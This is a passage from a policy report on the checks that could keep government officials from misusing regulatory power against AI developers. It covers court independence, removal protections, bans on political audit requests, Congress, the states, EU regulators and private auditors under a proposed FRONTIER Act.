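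Personnel records can reveal pressure that such an index misses. *Making Judges Independent* (Feld and Voigt, 2004) describes research by Mark Ramseyer and Eric Rasmusen on 276 Japanese judges. Those who decided a case against the government risked less attractive postings afterwards. Judges with secure jobs and salaries can therefore still have a career incentive to rule for the government.

### Divided power

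Judges depend on others to carry out their rulings, so courts should work better where power is divided. The 2014 study supports this. It estimated a positive effect of de facto independence only in countries that scored at least 3 for checks and balances, on a scale that ran from 1 to 8 in its sample, and the effect grew with the score. Feld and Voigt found the same pattern in 73 countries in 2004. They also found a stronger effect in presidential than in parliamentary systems, but that result didn't reappear in the 2014 study's larger sample.

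Witold Henisz, who studies political risk to businesses, measured divided power by counting veto points, the bodies that can each block a change of policy. He adjusted the count for party control, because a chamber rarely blocks a president whose allies control it. In *The Institutional Environment for Infrastructure Investment* (2002), he used two centuries of data from more than 100 countries and found that infrastructure investment was higher where policy was harder to change.

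A hypothetical case shows why party control matters. A president wants a law giving the state control of an AI developer, and the law must get past two legislative chambers and a court. If each independently has a 50% chance of blocking it, the law has a one-in-eight chance of surviving. If the president's party controls both chambers and they always obey him, only the court might block the law, and its chance of surviving rises to one in two.

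Veto points protect a firm much less when a minister misuses a power she already has, because she doesn't need a new law and a divided legislature may be unable to take the power away. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 under an existing export statute, so no other body had to agree. Veto points can also block a safety law that the country badly needs.

In *Unbundling Institutions*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2005) examined whether limits on rulers cause prosperity by comparing former European colonies on a 1–7 score for constraints on the executive. To separate cause from effect, they used the death rates that European settlers had faced. Settlers tended to build institutions that limited rulers in places where they survived, while colonial powers more often set up regimes to extract wealth where disease killed settlers. They argue that these death rates affect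 incomes today only through the institutions that resulted.

In the main comparison of 51 countries, a rise of one standard deviation in constraints, about two points on the scale, raised income per person to more than six times its level (1.9 standard deviations) and investment by about nine percentage points of GDP (1.2 standard deviations). The income estimate is very imprecise, with a reported margin of error running from roughly two to twenty times.

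The quality of ordinary contract enforcement made much less difference. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that a lender facing slow courts can charge more interest or deal only with people he trusts. But he can't write a contract that protects him from the state, because the state enforces the contracts. Braunfels (2016) later separated political limits on rulers from the rules that protect property in *Further Unbundling Institutions*. Among former colonies, he found that political limits had a strong effect on income. He found some evidence that property rules had an effect and none that contract enforcement did.

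### Do good institutions cause growth, or follow it?

Rich countries can afford better judges, so prosperity may lead to independent courts as well as result from them. La Porta and colleagues repeated their analysis on 43 former colonies, many of which inherited their legal systems, and on 44 countries that had kept the same constitution since 1980. The results held in both groups. Recent prosperity is therefore less likely to have shaped the rules, but some older feature of a country could still explain both its rules and its prosperity.

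*Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004), which Edward Glaeser wrote with three of the four economists behind *Judicial Checks and Balances*, made a more basic objection. Ratings of expropriation risk record how a government has recently behaved, so a dictator who chooses to leave business alone scores well even though nothing would stop him from changing his mind. The paper also argued that European settlers brought education as well as institutions, so settler deaths can't isolate the effect of limits on rulers. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that expropriation ratings partly measure outcomes and therefore prefer their score for executive constraints, but this doesn't answer the point about education.

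The death rates are doubtful. David Albouy (2012) found that only 28 of the 64 countries in the original data had rates from within their own borders, while the other 36 had rates borrowed from places with supposedly similar diseases. Acemoglu and his co-authors replied that their results hold when they limit the influence of the most extreme rates.

Taken together, the studies suggest that real limits on rulers probably encourage investment, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. The best evidence that courts restrain officials still comes from cases in which officials obeyed a judge's ruling against the government.

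### Courts under authoritarian rule

Some governments protect most property but tolerate little dissent. La Porta and colleagues name Singapore, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia as scoring high on economic freedom and low on political freedom. These countries are exceptions in the data, but they matter to a company deciding where to put a data centre.

Yuhua Wang's *Tying the Autocrat's Hands* (2015) argues that China's rulers have let courts become fairer in commercial disputes while keeping control of political cases. Wang says they do this to attract investors who could take valuable assets elsewhere and have no powerful friends to protect them. Foreign companies fit that description well, while businesspeople with a patron in the party have less need of fair courts.

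A foreign AI company might get a fair hearing in China in a dispute with a supplier over faulty chips, but it is unlikely to get one if the regulator rejected its model for how it answers political questions. China's rulers also decide whether a dispute counts as commercial or political, and that can change suddenly, as when regulators halted Ant Group's share offering after its founder criticized them in a speech.

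### From a country to a company

The statistics are averages over many ordinary firms, and a leading AI developer is not ordinary. Seizing a shoe factory would frighten other manufacturers and gain the government little. A government may want control of a frontier model much more, and it can hope that other investors will treat the case as an exception. Good national scores therefore give a strategic company less assurance than they give the average one.

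China's growth figures are a poor guide to the risks companies face there. The country grew so much faster than the studies would predict that Voigt and colleagues treated it as an outlier and adjusted for it separately. Their result doesn't measure how risky China is for a particular company, and rapid growth didn't protect Ant.

The scores also change slowly. The de facto index draws on events from 1970 to 2010 because the researchers thought governments earn a reputation over decades. A president who began defying or avoiding courts last year would barely change a country's score. The older study gives the United States its highest mark for judicial independence, but the government still obtained its stake in Intel.

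How well a single developer is protected often depends more on the statute the government uses than on the country. Anthropic defeated one of the Pentagon's two designations but lost its case against the other, largely because Congress had written the two underlying laws differently.

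## Which checks inside government restrain a regulator?

A well-drafted statute helps a developer in court, but usually only after an official has acted. Other checks can stop the official earlier. The regulator may be free to ignore a minister's wishes, and the law may forbid the minister to express them. Staff may refuse to carry out an order, and legislators may learn of it and object.

### Protection from dismissal

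An official can more easily refuse a president who can't dismiss her. When Congress created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914, it gave the agency five commissioners with long fixed terms and allowed no more than three to come from one party. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

President Franklin Roosevelt tested that rule in 1933 by dismissing William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, to make room for someone friendlier to the New Deal. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled for Humphrey's estate, reasoning that the FTC's work was closer to legislating and judging than to executing the law. Congress later created dozens of similar agencies, and disputes over such dismissals were rare for ninety years.

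In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of misconduct and said only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Members of at least eight agencies sued over their own removals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

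Slaughter lost *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), in which six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an agency executes the law when it makes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues them, so the president must be able to dismiss the people who run it.

The three dissenters pointed out that a president can now get around a party-balance rule by dismissing every member from the other party, as Trump had at the FTC. The FTC therefore had no Democratic commissioner to read the files and object publicly when it confirmed its investigation of AI developers that September. A minority commissioner can't block much but can criticise the agency, as Anna Gomez did over the FCC's treatment of ABC, though the president can now dismiss her too.

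Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about a president who controls every agency at once. He wrote that a company out of favour might survive an FCC investigation, then face a hostile FTC rule and a case before the workplace-safety agency. Claims against Turkey's Doğan group accumulated in a similar way.

### What Congress could still build

The ruling changes little for the FRONTIER Act, because the Act would give emergency powers to the commerce secretary, whom the president could already dismiss. It matters more to anyone who wants an AI commission that is independent of the White House.

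| New AI body | Could Congress protect its members from dismissal? |
|---|---|
| Commission that licenses, suspends or fines developers | No |
| Board that investigates accidents and reports to Congress | Perhaps |
| Specialist court that hears developers' appeals | Undecided |
| Body modelled on the Federal Reserve | Very unlikely |

The majority accepted that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work, and it distinguished gathering information from enforcing the law. This reasoning might cover an accident board, but the dissenters listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies that could lose their independence. The majority left open whether Congress may protect judges on specialist bodies such as the Tax Court. It also suggested that the Federal Reserve might be an exception because it follows the tradition of the country's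 first national banks, a tradition that an AI regulator does not share.

Protection from removal has so far held at the Federal Reserve. Trump tried to remove one of its governors, Lisa Cook, in August 2025, but the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that she could stay while her case continued. The administration had not let her argue her side (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). If she could be removed that way, Roberts wrote, her protection would be "little more than at-will employment" (quoted by Ballotpedia). Trump may still be able to remove her if he can prove good cause.

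Congress could also create a powerful AI agency that lacks the independence it intended. When the U.S. Supreme Court finds that a clause protecting officials from dismissal is unconstitutional, it usually strikes out the clause and leaves the agency's powers in place. Legislators who would grant a suspension power only to an independent commission should therefore specify in the statute that the power ends if a court removes the protection.

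### A ban on political requests

Congress enacted section 7217 of the tax code in 1998, with Nixon's attempts to misuse tax audits in mind. The section, available on govinfo, makes it a crime for senior officials to ask the Internal Revenue Service, directly or indirectly, to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. The law containing it passed 402 to 8 in the House and 96 to 2 in the Senate, according to Accounting Today's *Can IRS Criminal Investigation be politicized*.

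US law bans the president, the vice president, the staff of their offices and cabinet members other than the attorney general from trying to influence taxpayer audits and other investigations. A tax official who receives such a request must report it to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. Anyone who wilfully breaks either rule faces up to five years in prison and a $5,000 fine, according to PolicyRisk's *§7217 Prohibition on executive branch influence over taxpayer audits and other investigations*.

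There are three exceptions. An official may pass on a taxpayer's own written request, or ask for tax return information through a separate legal procedure. The Treasury secretary may also request audits that follow from a change in tax policy.

Prosecutors appear never to have charged anyone under section 7217. It may have deterred officials, but it would be hard to enforce because the Justice Department would have to prosecute, and the attorney general answers to the president. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, presidents have also had broad immunity from prosecution for official acts.

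In 2026 the ban became relevant to the president's own taxes. Trump had sued the tax service, and a letter from Democratic senators Warren and Wyden (2026) cites a provision on audits of his returns in the May settlement. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) argued that any settlement stopping the service's routine examination of a president's returns would break the law. A settlement is a convenient way to attempt this because the Justice Department negotiates it, and the attorney general, who heads the department, is the only cabinet member exempt from the ban.

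An equivalent for AI should also cover the attorney general. It could forbid senior officials outside the regulator to request an audit, licence decision or suspension of a named developer, or to ask the regulator to drop or delay one. It should also cover requests to licensed private auditors. If the Commerce Department were the regulator, the rule couldn't bind the commerce secretary, who would make the decisions, but it could protect her from White House pressure.

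The AI rule would need an exception for urgent warnings. If an intelligence agency learns that thieves have copied a model's weights, it must be able to tell the regulator immediately. The warning should be in writing, and the regulator should keep it for a judge. The developer Elm had its model suspended after a call from the minister's office. A written record would show whether that call was about an attack on the grid or about the founder's testimony.

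The threat of prison does little if nobody will prosecute. Congress could instead require a regulator who received an unrecorded request from an official to prove that she would have issued the same order without it. The developer could then enforce the rule itself by suing.

The record should also include what companies ask for. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A log of contacts would help outsiders check Commerce's claim that it followed proper procedure.

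Even a well-enforced ban on presidential requests would miss officials who act without being asked. After Trump publicly attacked ABC, the head of the FCC had little need for a private request to know what he wanted. After *Slaughter*, government lawyers might also argue that Congress can't stop a president from directing officials who exercise his power. A duty to record the president's requests should be easier to defend than a ban on making them.

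### Staff who refuse or report

A president still needs officials to carry out his orders. Nixon's tax commissioner refused to investigate a list of the president's opponents, although Nixon could have dismissed him. Career staff can refuse more easily because the law generally protects them from dismissal for political reasons.

A case in New York shows what officials can achieve by refusing an order. In February 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors to drop corruption charges against the mayor, Eric Adams, partly because the case was distracting him from helping with immigration enforcement. The department wanted to be able to charge him again later. The acting head of the prosecutors' office resigned rather than comply, as did several colleagues. The department found someone else to sign the request, but the resignations had made the dispute public. The judge then dismissed the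 charges permanently, so nobody could control the mayor by threatening to revive them. Adams and the department denied making a deal.

Officials can also bypass staff by giving the job to someone more willing, as the Pentagon did when its negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote the risk assessment of Anthropic.

Presidents can weaken civil-service protection by reclassifying jobs. The law lets them dismiss people in policy-making positions more easily, and Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule moved tens of thousands more posts into that category. An AI statute could state that the people who test models and write up the results do not make policy. Otherwise, a scientist might lose her job for finding that a model was safe when its developer had criticized the government.

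Inspectors general investigate their own agencies. They can read files and interview staff but can't reverse an agency's decisions. In 2013 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that the IRS had selected groups for extra scrutiny by names such as "Tea Party", and later found that staff had also used some left-wing terms. Section 7217 would not have prevented this, because it covers only requests from outside the IRS.

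The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) is part of the Treasury but operates independently (*Semiannual Report to Congress*, 2026). It completed 900 investigations in six months (*Semiannual Report to Congress*, 2025), though that total doesn't show how many concerned political pressure.

The president can dismiss inspectors general if he gives Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing so. A judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but she didn't reinstate them because he could give notice and dismiss them again. The *For Our Republic Act* (Merkley, 2026) would bar a president from nominating his own current or former political appointees as inspectors general. This would make it harder to appoint a loyalist, but it wouldn't limit the president's power to dismiss an independent inspector general.

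Whistleblowers depend on similar bodies. A federal employee who loses her job for reporting misconduct can generally appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but the board had too few members to decide appeals for much of 2025, after Trump removed one of them. An AI regulator's employees might also have evidence that includes military secrets or a developer's source code, so the law should name people outside the agency who may receive it, such as the relevant committees of Congress.

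### Legislators

Congressional committees can demand documents and testimony, and they sometimes obtain records that no court has seen. In November 2026 Brian Mast, a Republican committee chairman, released licensing records showing how many AI chips his own party's administration had approved for China. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had cleared Tencent to buy 150,000 chips and Alibaba 75,000, and the Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies.

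Congress is more likely to scrutinize a regulator when its majority and the president belong to different parties. In January 2027 Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Lawyer up’* (2026) reported that Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, has promised to entangle Trump in "legislative razor wire". The planned subjects of inquiry include the FCC, chip exports and AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Committees could also ask for the evidence behind the June letter to Anthropic, which might settle whether the jailbreak was the real reason for the letter.

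The administration can delay congressional investigations. The House subpoenaed Trump's former White House lawyer Don McGahn in 2019, but he didn't testify until 2021, after Trump had left office. A president can also veto a law that takes away his powers. To override a veto, the new majorities would need as many as 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

A duty to inform Congress can restrain a regulator even if Congress does nothing. Judge Lin ruled against Hegseth partly because his letters to congressional committees about Anthropic were inadequate.

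Congressional committees can coerce firms too. After the election, someone suggested televised trials of technology executives, and Senator Ed Markey replied that Democrats would need "to plant new forests" for their subpoenas. Ron Wyden, who is in line to chair the Senate Finance Committee, has promised to make certain banks and drug companies answer for "enabling Trump's corruption", according to PBS News' *After taking control of Congress, Democrats vow major probes* (2026).

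Republicans have used the same methods. When they won Congress in 2024, the policy analyst Adam Thierer predicted in Tech Policy Press' *Republicans won the House and Senate* that there would be more attempts to "browbeat" companies without passing laws. Committees later investigated how companies had answered Justice Department subpoenas under the previous administration, according to MoFo's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly*. A developer that cooperates with one administration may therefore have to defend its cooperation to Congress under the next.

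A company has less protection against a congressional committee than against an agency. Congress may investigate only for a legislative purpose, but courts interpret that broadly, and the Constitution shields members from lawsuits over their official work. To challenge a subpoena it considers abusive, a company usually has to refuse it and risk punishment for contempt. But a committee can't suspend a model or revoke a licence. It has to apply pressure through publicity, legal costs and the threat of new laws.

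A firm may also be less willing to give in to the president if it expects a later investigation. In the earlier worked example, a firm conceded because conceding would cost it $1.5 billion and resisting for 45 days would cost $1.78 billion. If it expected a future Congress to expose the deal, costing it another $300 million, conceding would cost $1.8 billion, slightly more than resisting, so the firm would resist. Committees create this incentive by investigating what officials demanded. If they mainly punish the companies that gave in, the next firm has more reason to hide its concession.

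### States

A federal system has more than one enforcer, which protects the public if the president shields a friendly company. If the FTC ignored a dangerous model because its owner was a donor, California or Illinois could still enforce its own AI law. Democrats gained the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November, so more states may be willing to act when the federal government doesn't.

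States can do much less for a company that the federal government is persecuting. California can buy the company's products and support its lawsuit, but it can't make federal officials cancel an export restriction, restore a contract or reopen a suspended broadcasting licence application.

Each additional enforcer is another official who might misuse their power. If each of ten state attorneys general independently had a 5 percent chance of pursuing a developer in bad faith in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40 percent. Enforcers may also follow one another, as the FTC followed Texas and Missouri in demanding Media Matters' records.

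Current state AI laws limit this danger because their fines are small for a frontier developer and none of them lets a state stop a model. If states could fine developers for failing to report accidents, but only a single federal authority could order suspensions, the benefit of rival enforcers would remain at a fairly low risk. States' general consumer-protection laws would still be a problem, since Missouri used one when it complained about chatbots' opinions of Trump.

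### The EU's two standards of independence

EU law requires data-protection authorities to be more independent than the EU's own AI regulator, the AI Office. Each national data-protection authority must act with "complete independence" and may not take instructions from anybody. The AI Office is part of the European Commission. Its staff work under political commissioners, and the Commission decides on fines.

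EU courts have enforced the stronger standard. In 2010 the Court of Justice ruled against Germany because its state governments supervised some data-protection authorities. The judges didn't require evidence of interference, because they thought the risk alone could lead an authority to anticipate what the government wanted, which they called "prior compliance". In 2014 the court ruled against Hungary for ending a data-protection commissioner's term early, but by then he had been out of office for more than two years.

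The AI Office has some distance from national politics. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, so a French minister couldn't lawfully tell the Commission to suspend an American competitor of the French developer Mistral. But the Commission also negotiates trade agreements, and may be tempted to use an investigation of an American company as leverage.

In September 2025 the European Commission reportedly delayed a competition fine against Google because its trade commissioner feared the effect on talks with Washington. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. The delay favoured Google, but a regulator that can delay a fine to help trade talks could also rush one for the same reason. Moving AI enforcement from the Commission to a separate agency would reduce this danger, but it would take time and require new legislation, and the Commission's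 AI Office already has too few staff.

### Who controls an insulated agency?

Roberts objects to independent agencies mainly because voters can't hold anyone responsible for what the agencies do. If a president controls the regulator, the public knows whom to blame for a bad decision and can vote against him or his party. Roberts also argues that independent agencies don't escape politics, because officials who are free of the president depend more on Congress.

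An agency insulated from presidential control can treat a firm badly. The Consumer Product Safety Commission pursued Leachco, a small Oklahoma company, for four years over an alleged product hazard. The agency's own administrative judge ruled for the company, and the commission then dropped the case but erased the ruling so that other firms couldn't cite it. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* cites the case as a reason for presidential control. The group campaigns against regulation, but its complaint is fair. But the company's best protection came from a judge inside the agency who was independent enough to rule against the agency.

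Germany raised the democratic objection in its own case. The Court of Justice answered that a parliament can appoint an authority's leaders, require regular reports and write the law the authority applies, while courts review its decisions. That answer is convincing for individual cases, because voters' legitimate interest in how strict AI rules should be does not extend to having the regulator punish a company for criticising the government.

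A decision to suspend a country's most capable model is close to being both. It concerns one company, but a mistake could disrupt hospitals or leave a power grid open to attack, and voters should be able to hold an elected politician responsible. An accountable official could therefore order a brief suspension, and an independent body could decide whether to extend it. In the United States, that body would probably have to be a court or a specialist tribunal of the kind whose independence the Supreme Court has not yet ruled on.

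## Do private auditors take the lever out of political hands?

A president can dismiss the head of a safety agency but not a partner in a private audit firm. Under one proposal, private bodies would judge whether developers' safety measures are adequate, and the state would only license those bodies. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield described an early version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Governments would set the goals, and licensed private regulators would compete for developers' business by finding better ways to meet those goals.

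Supporters of private auditors usually point to skill and speed, because a private body can match industry pay for engineers and change its tests without a year of rulemaking. Independence from politicians would be another benefit, but American law limits how much Congress can grant. In a 2025 case about telephone subsidies, the Supreme Court accepted a private body's role in a federal programme because the body answered to a government agency. The more an auditor's verdict binds a developer, the more control officials will probably need over the auditor.

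### Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon, committing a serious crime without human oversight or escaping control.

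Section 4 would require a wider group of developers to undergo a simpler yearly audit, which would check whether each one follows its own published safety plan. The largest firms would need both audits.

An IVO could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it will fix, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the planned fixes are enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send its formal response to the government and publish a redacted copy of the report. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could then consider an emergency order.

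Simultaneous reporting stops a developer from pressing its auditor to soften a finding before officials see it. But it also means a mistake reaches the government before the developer can point it out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors. The bill could allow three days for corrections and require the IVO to keep its original draft for officials to inspect.

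Victims of a disaster could rarely sue the IVO that had approved the model successfully. They would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. An IVO that had followed the rules could not be held liable. Some protection makes sense, because a single billion-dollar judgment would ruin a small auditor. But this protection also means that an IVO's main fear is losing its government licence.

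### How officials get back in

The under secretary of commerce for AI security would decide which IVOs get a licence. He would have to find every element of an applicant's plan adequate, so he could reject almost any applicant. He could also favour the industry by licensing nobody, because developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after he licensed the first one able to take on a client.

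The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. An IVO therefore risks its licence if it approves a model and the under secretary later disagrees, but it risks much less if it wrongly condemns one. If officials were known to dislike a developer, its IVO might become stricter without being asked.

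Federal law normally gives a licence-holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem before an agency revokes its licence. The rule has an exception for public safety, which an AI regulator could easily cite. Section 5 sets no grace period for a developer to find another IVO if its current one loses its licence.

The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings, see whether the developer had made the recommended changes, or monitor a significant change in risk. These purposes are sensible, since nobody should have to wait six months for the next report after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. But Section 5 doesn't limit the number of orders or require written reasons, and a developer that refused could owe $1 million a day. Cedar, the invented firm whose chief executive testified against a government bill, could receive four such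 orders in a year while its competitors received none, and each order would look reasonable on its own.

Officials could also read what the IVO collects. The under secretary and the attorney general could see the unredacted report and its supporting material on request. Section 5 exempts these documents from freedom-of-information requests, which keeps them from the public and competitors, but it doesn't stop the officials who hold them from using them in an unrelated investigation. State attorneys general could sign up for the reports too, though the bill doesn't make clear whether they would get the full version. They include Missouri's, whose office demanded Microsoft's training documents in 2025.

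An IVO would have no veto, since the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order against a developer even if its IVO was satisfied. Its report would still be useful in court, because a judge who suspected a pretext would have a technical opinion written outside the government before the dispute began. The report would also give a regulator facing a real danger better evidence.

All this assumes that the auditor is willing to disagree with the government. The FTC's investigation of AI developers already covers METR, the research group that analysed incidents for OpenAI and Anthropic. Nothing published suggests that the agency is punishing METR for its findings, but an evaluator in that position might hesitate to contradict an official.

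### Auditors who want to be hired again

Under Section 5, the developer picks its own IVO, so the IVO also has a reason to please its client. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work, and approved accounts that hid billions in debt.

The best evidence on how to keep private auditors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment there. Ordinary auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were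 about 80 percent less likely to report a polluting factory as compliant, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made all the changes together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most.

A smokestack reading is also much easier to repeat than a judgment about whether a company could lose control of its model, so spot checks would probably work less well for an IVO's conclusions than for its test results.

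### The suit against Standard & Poor's

Standard & Poor's (S&P), which rates borrowers' credit, has been in trouble over its dealings with both its clients and the government. Banks paid it to rate the securities they built from home loans. In February 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P for $5 billion, alleging that it inflated those ratings between 2004 and 2007 to keep the banks' business.

S&P answered that the suit was retaliation. In August 2011 it had cut the United States' credit rating from AAA to AA+. Harold McGraw, the chairman of its parent company, swore that the treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner, had phoned him three days later and warned that the government would respond. Geithner denied threatening him. The department had not sued Moody's, a competitor that had also given high ratings to bad mortgage securities but had kept the country's rating at AAA. In 2014 the judge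 ordered the government to hand over some documents about the retaliation claim.

He never ruled on it. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to federal and state authorities and to withdraw the allegation of retaliation. It also admitted that it had considered its relations with the banks when deciding how to update one of its rating models.

The withdrawal is weak evidence of the government's motives, because a company trying to end a $5 billion lawsuit would probably have dropped the claim either way. The department was already investigating S&P's mortgage ratings before the downgrade, and Moody's paid $864 million in 2017 to settle similar claims. These facts matter more, and they make the suit look more like the case of Birch, the critic with a real safety failure, than like Cedar's. But if McGraw described Geithner's call accurately, the call was an improper threat even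 if nobody acted on it.

An IVO could face similar pressure if it criticised a model the government relied on. Section 5's immunity would protect it from most lawsuits after a catastrophe, but not from a tax audit or an investigation of its contracts.

### Who audits the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues say that auditors must be free of political as well as commercial influence, and propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron collapsed. The board inspects the firms that audit public companies and can fine or bar them. Its inspectors found that in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, although the inspectors deliberately pick difficult audits.

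The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's five members and approves its rules and budget. Congress gave the members strong protection from dismissal, but the Supreme Court removed it in 2010. In December 2017 the SEC replaced the whole board under Jay Clayton, its chairman in Trump's first term. In June 2021, under President Biden, the SEC dismissed the chairman it had appointed in 2017 and invited candidates for every seat. The next chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July 2025 at the request of Trump's new SEC chairman. House Republicans voted that year to abolish the board, but the plan failed in the Senate.

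Some of these changes had other explanations. By 2017 some members had stayed past the end of their terms, and board staff had leaked confidential inspection plans to KPMG, one of the firms they inspected. No public evidence shows that any of these boards pursued an audit firm because of its clients' politics. The changes mostly affected how strict the board was with the whole profession, which voters may reasonably want to influence. But a similar board for AI would oversee a handful of auditors with five or six important clients between them, so a general change of policy could be hard to distinguish from an attack on one developer.

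### Illinois and California

The Illinois law gives officials far less leverage over developers. Nobody licenses the auditors, and each developer chooses its own. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. The developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and can forbid copying and note-taking. State officials receive a redacted report.

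That restraint also weakens the audit. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor checks whether a company complies with its own standards, so a developer with a modest safety plan can pass easily.

California enacted two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by 2028 for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The agency must also write procedures for suspending them, and must consider, among other things, conduct that "reasonably calls into question" an IVO's integrity (text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). That phrase is vague, but an auditor without the designation loses less than it would if developers had to hire an IVO. An earlier version of the bill would have created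 a state commission on AI standards, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), but the legislature dropped the commission.

From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with California's AI laws to join a public register. Auditors join by supplying information about themselves and paying a fee, so officials have less room to turn away someone they dislike than under a licensing system. The law bars auditors from checking their own work or seeking a job with the client during an audit. Before removing an auditor from the register, the agency must give it written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

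| Law or bill | Must developers hire an auditor? | Who approves auditors? | What do officials receive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Section 5 | Yes, the largest | Commerce Department, by licence | Full reports; supporting material on request |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | Nobody | Redacted reports |
| California SB 813 | No | State agency, by designation | Yearly reports on the IVO's methods and funding |
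| California AB 1405 | No | State agency, by registration | Auditors' details and complaints about them |

An analyst quoted by MLex (2026) expects the California laws to lead to compulsory audits. DLA Piper notes that Virginia has ordered a study of IVOs. Several licensing states would protect an auditor better than one federal office, because an auditor that lost favour in Washington could still work elsewhere. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's bar on new state duties covers auditing, so the bill as introduced would remove that protection.

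### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), though Trump called it morally binding. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the results.

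Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government doesn't appoint the auditor and that the accord sets no testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves. Officials therefore can't revoke a licence or threaten a fine, but a company can hire a lenient auditor.

Trump said at the signing that he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he put Clayton, now his director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force that will coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. As SEC chairman, Clayton worked under statutes that defined what he could demand from a company. The accord gives its overseer no such powers, but it doesn't limit what he may ask for. A developer that needs export licences, security clearances or government contracts may find it hard to refuse his request to see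 an audit.

### Protecting the firm under audit

The FRONTIER Act's narrow definition of catastrophic risk would already protect developers, because a chatbot's rude answer about a president would not meet a threshold on the scale of 50 deaths. Orders for extra assessments should have to name the catastrophic risk that prompted them. Otherwise an official could use such an order to search through a critic's records.

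Congress could restrict the use of audit material as it restricts the use of tax returns. Since 1976, the tax code has kept returns confidential and let officials share them only for purposes listed in the law. A similar law for AI audits could let officials use the material to enforce the safety law and warn likely victims, and require a court order for any other use.

Auditors can test a model on the developer's computers, at the developer's site, and leave with only the results. Thieves would then gain less by breaking into the auditor's systems, and an official couldn't subpoena the model's weights from the auditor, which would have no copy. Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act expressly lets developers insist on this arrangement. Section 5 should spell out the same right, because it allows only "reasonable security protocols", narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business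 information.

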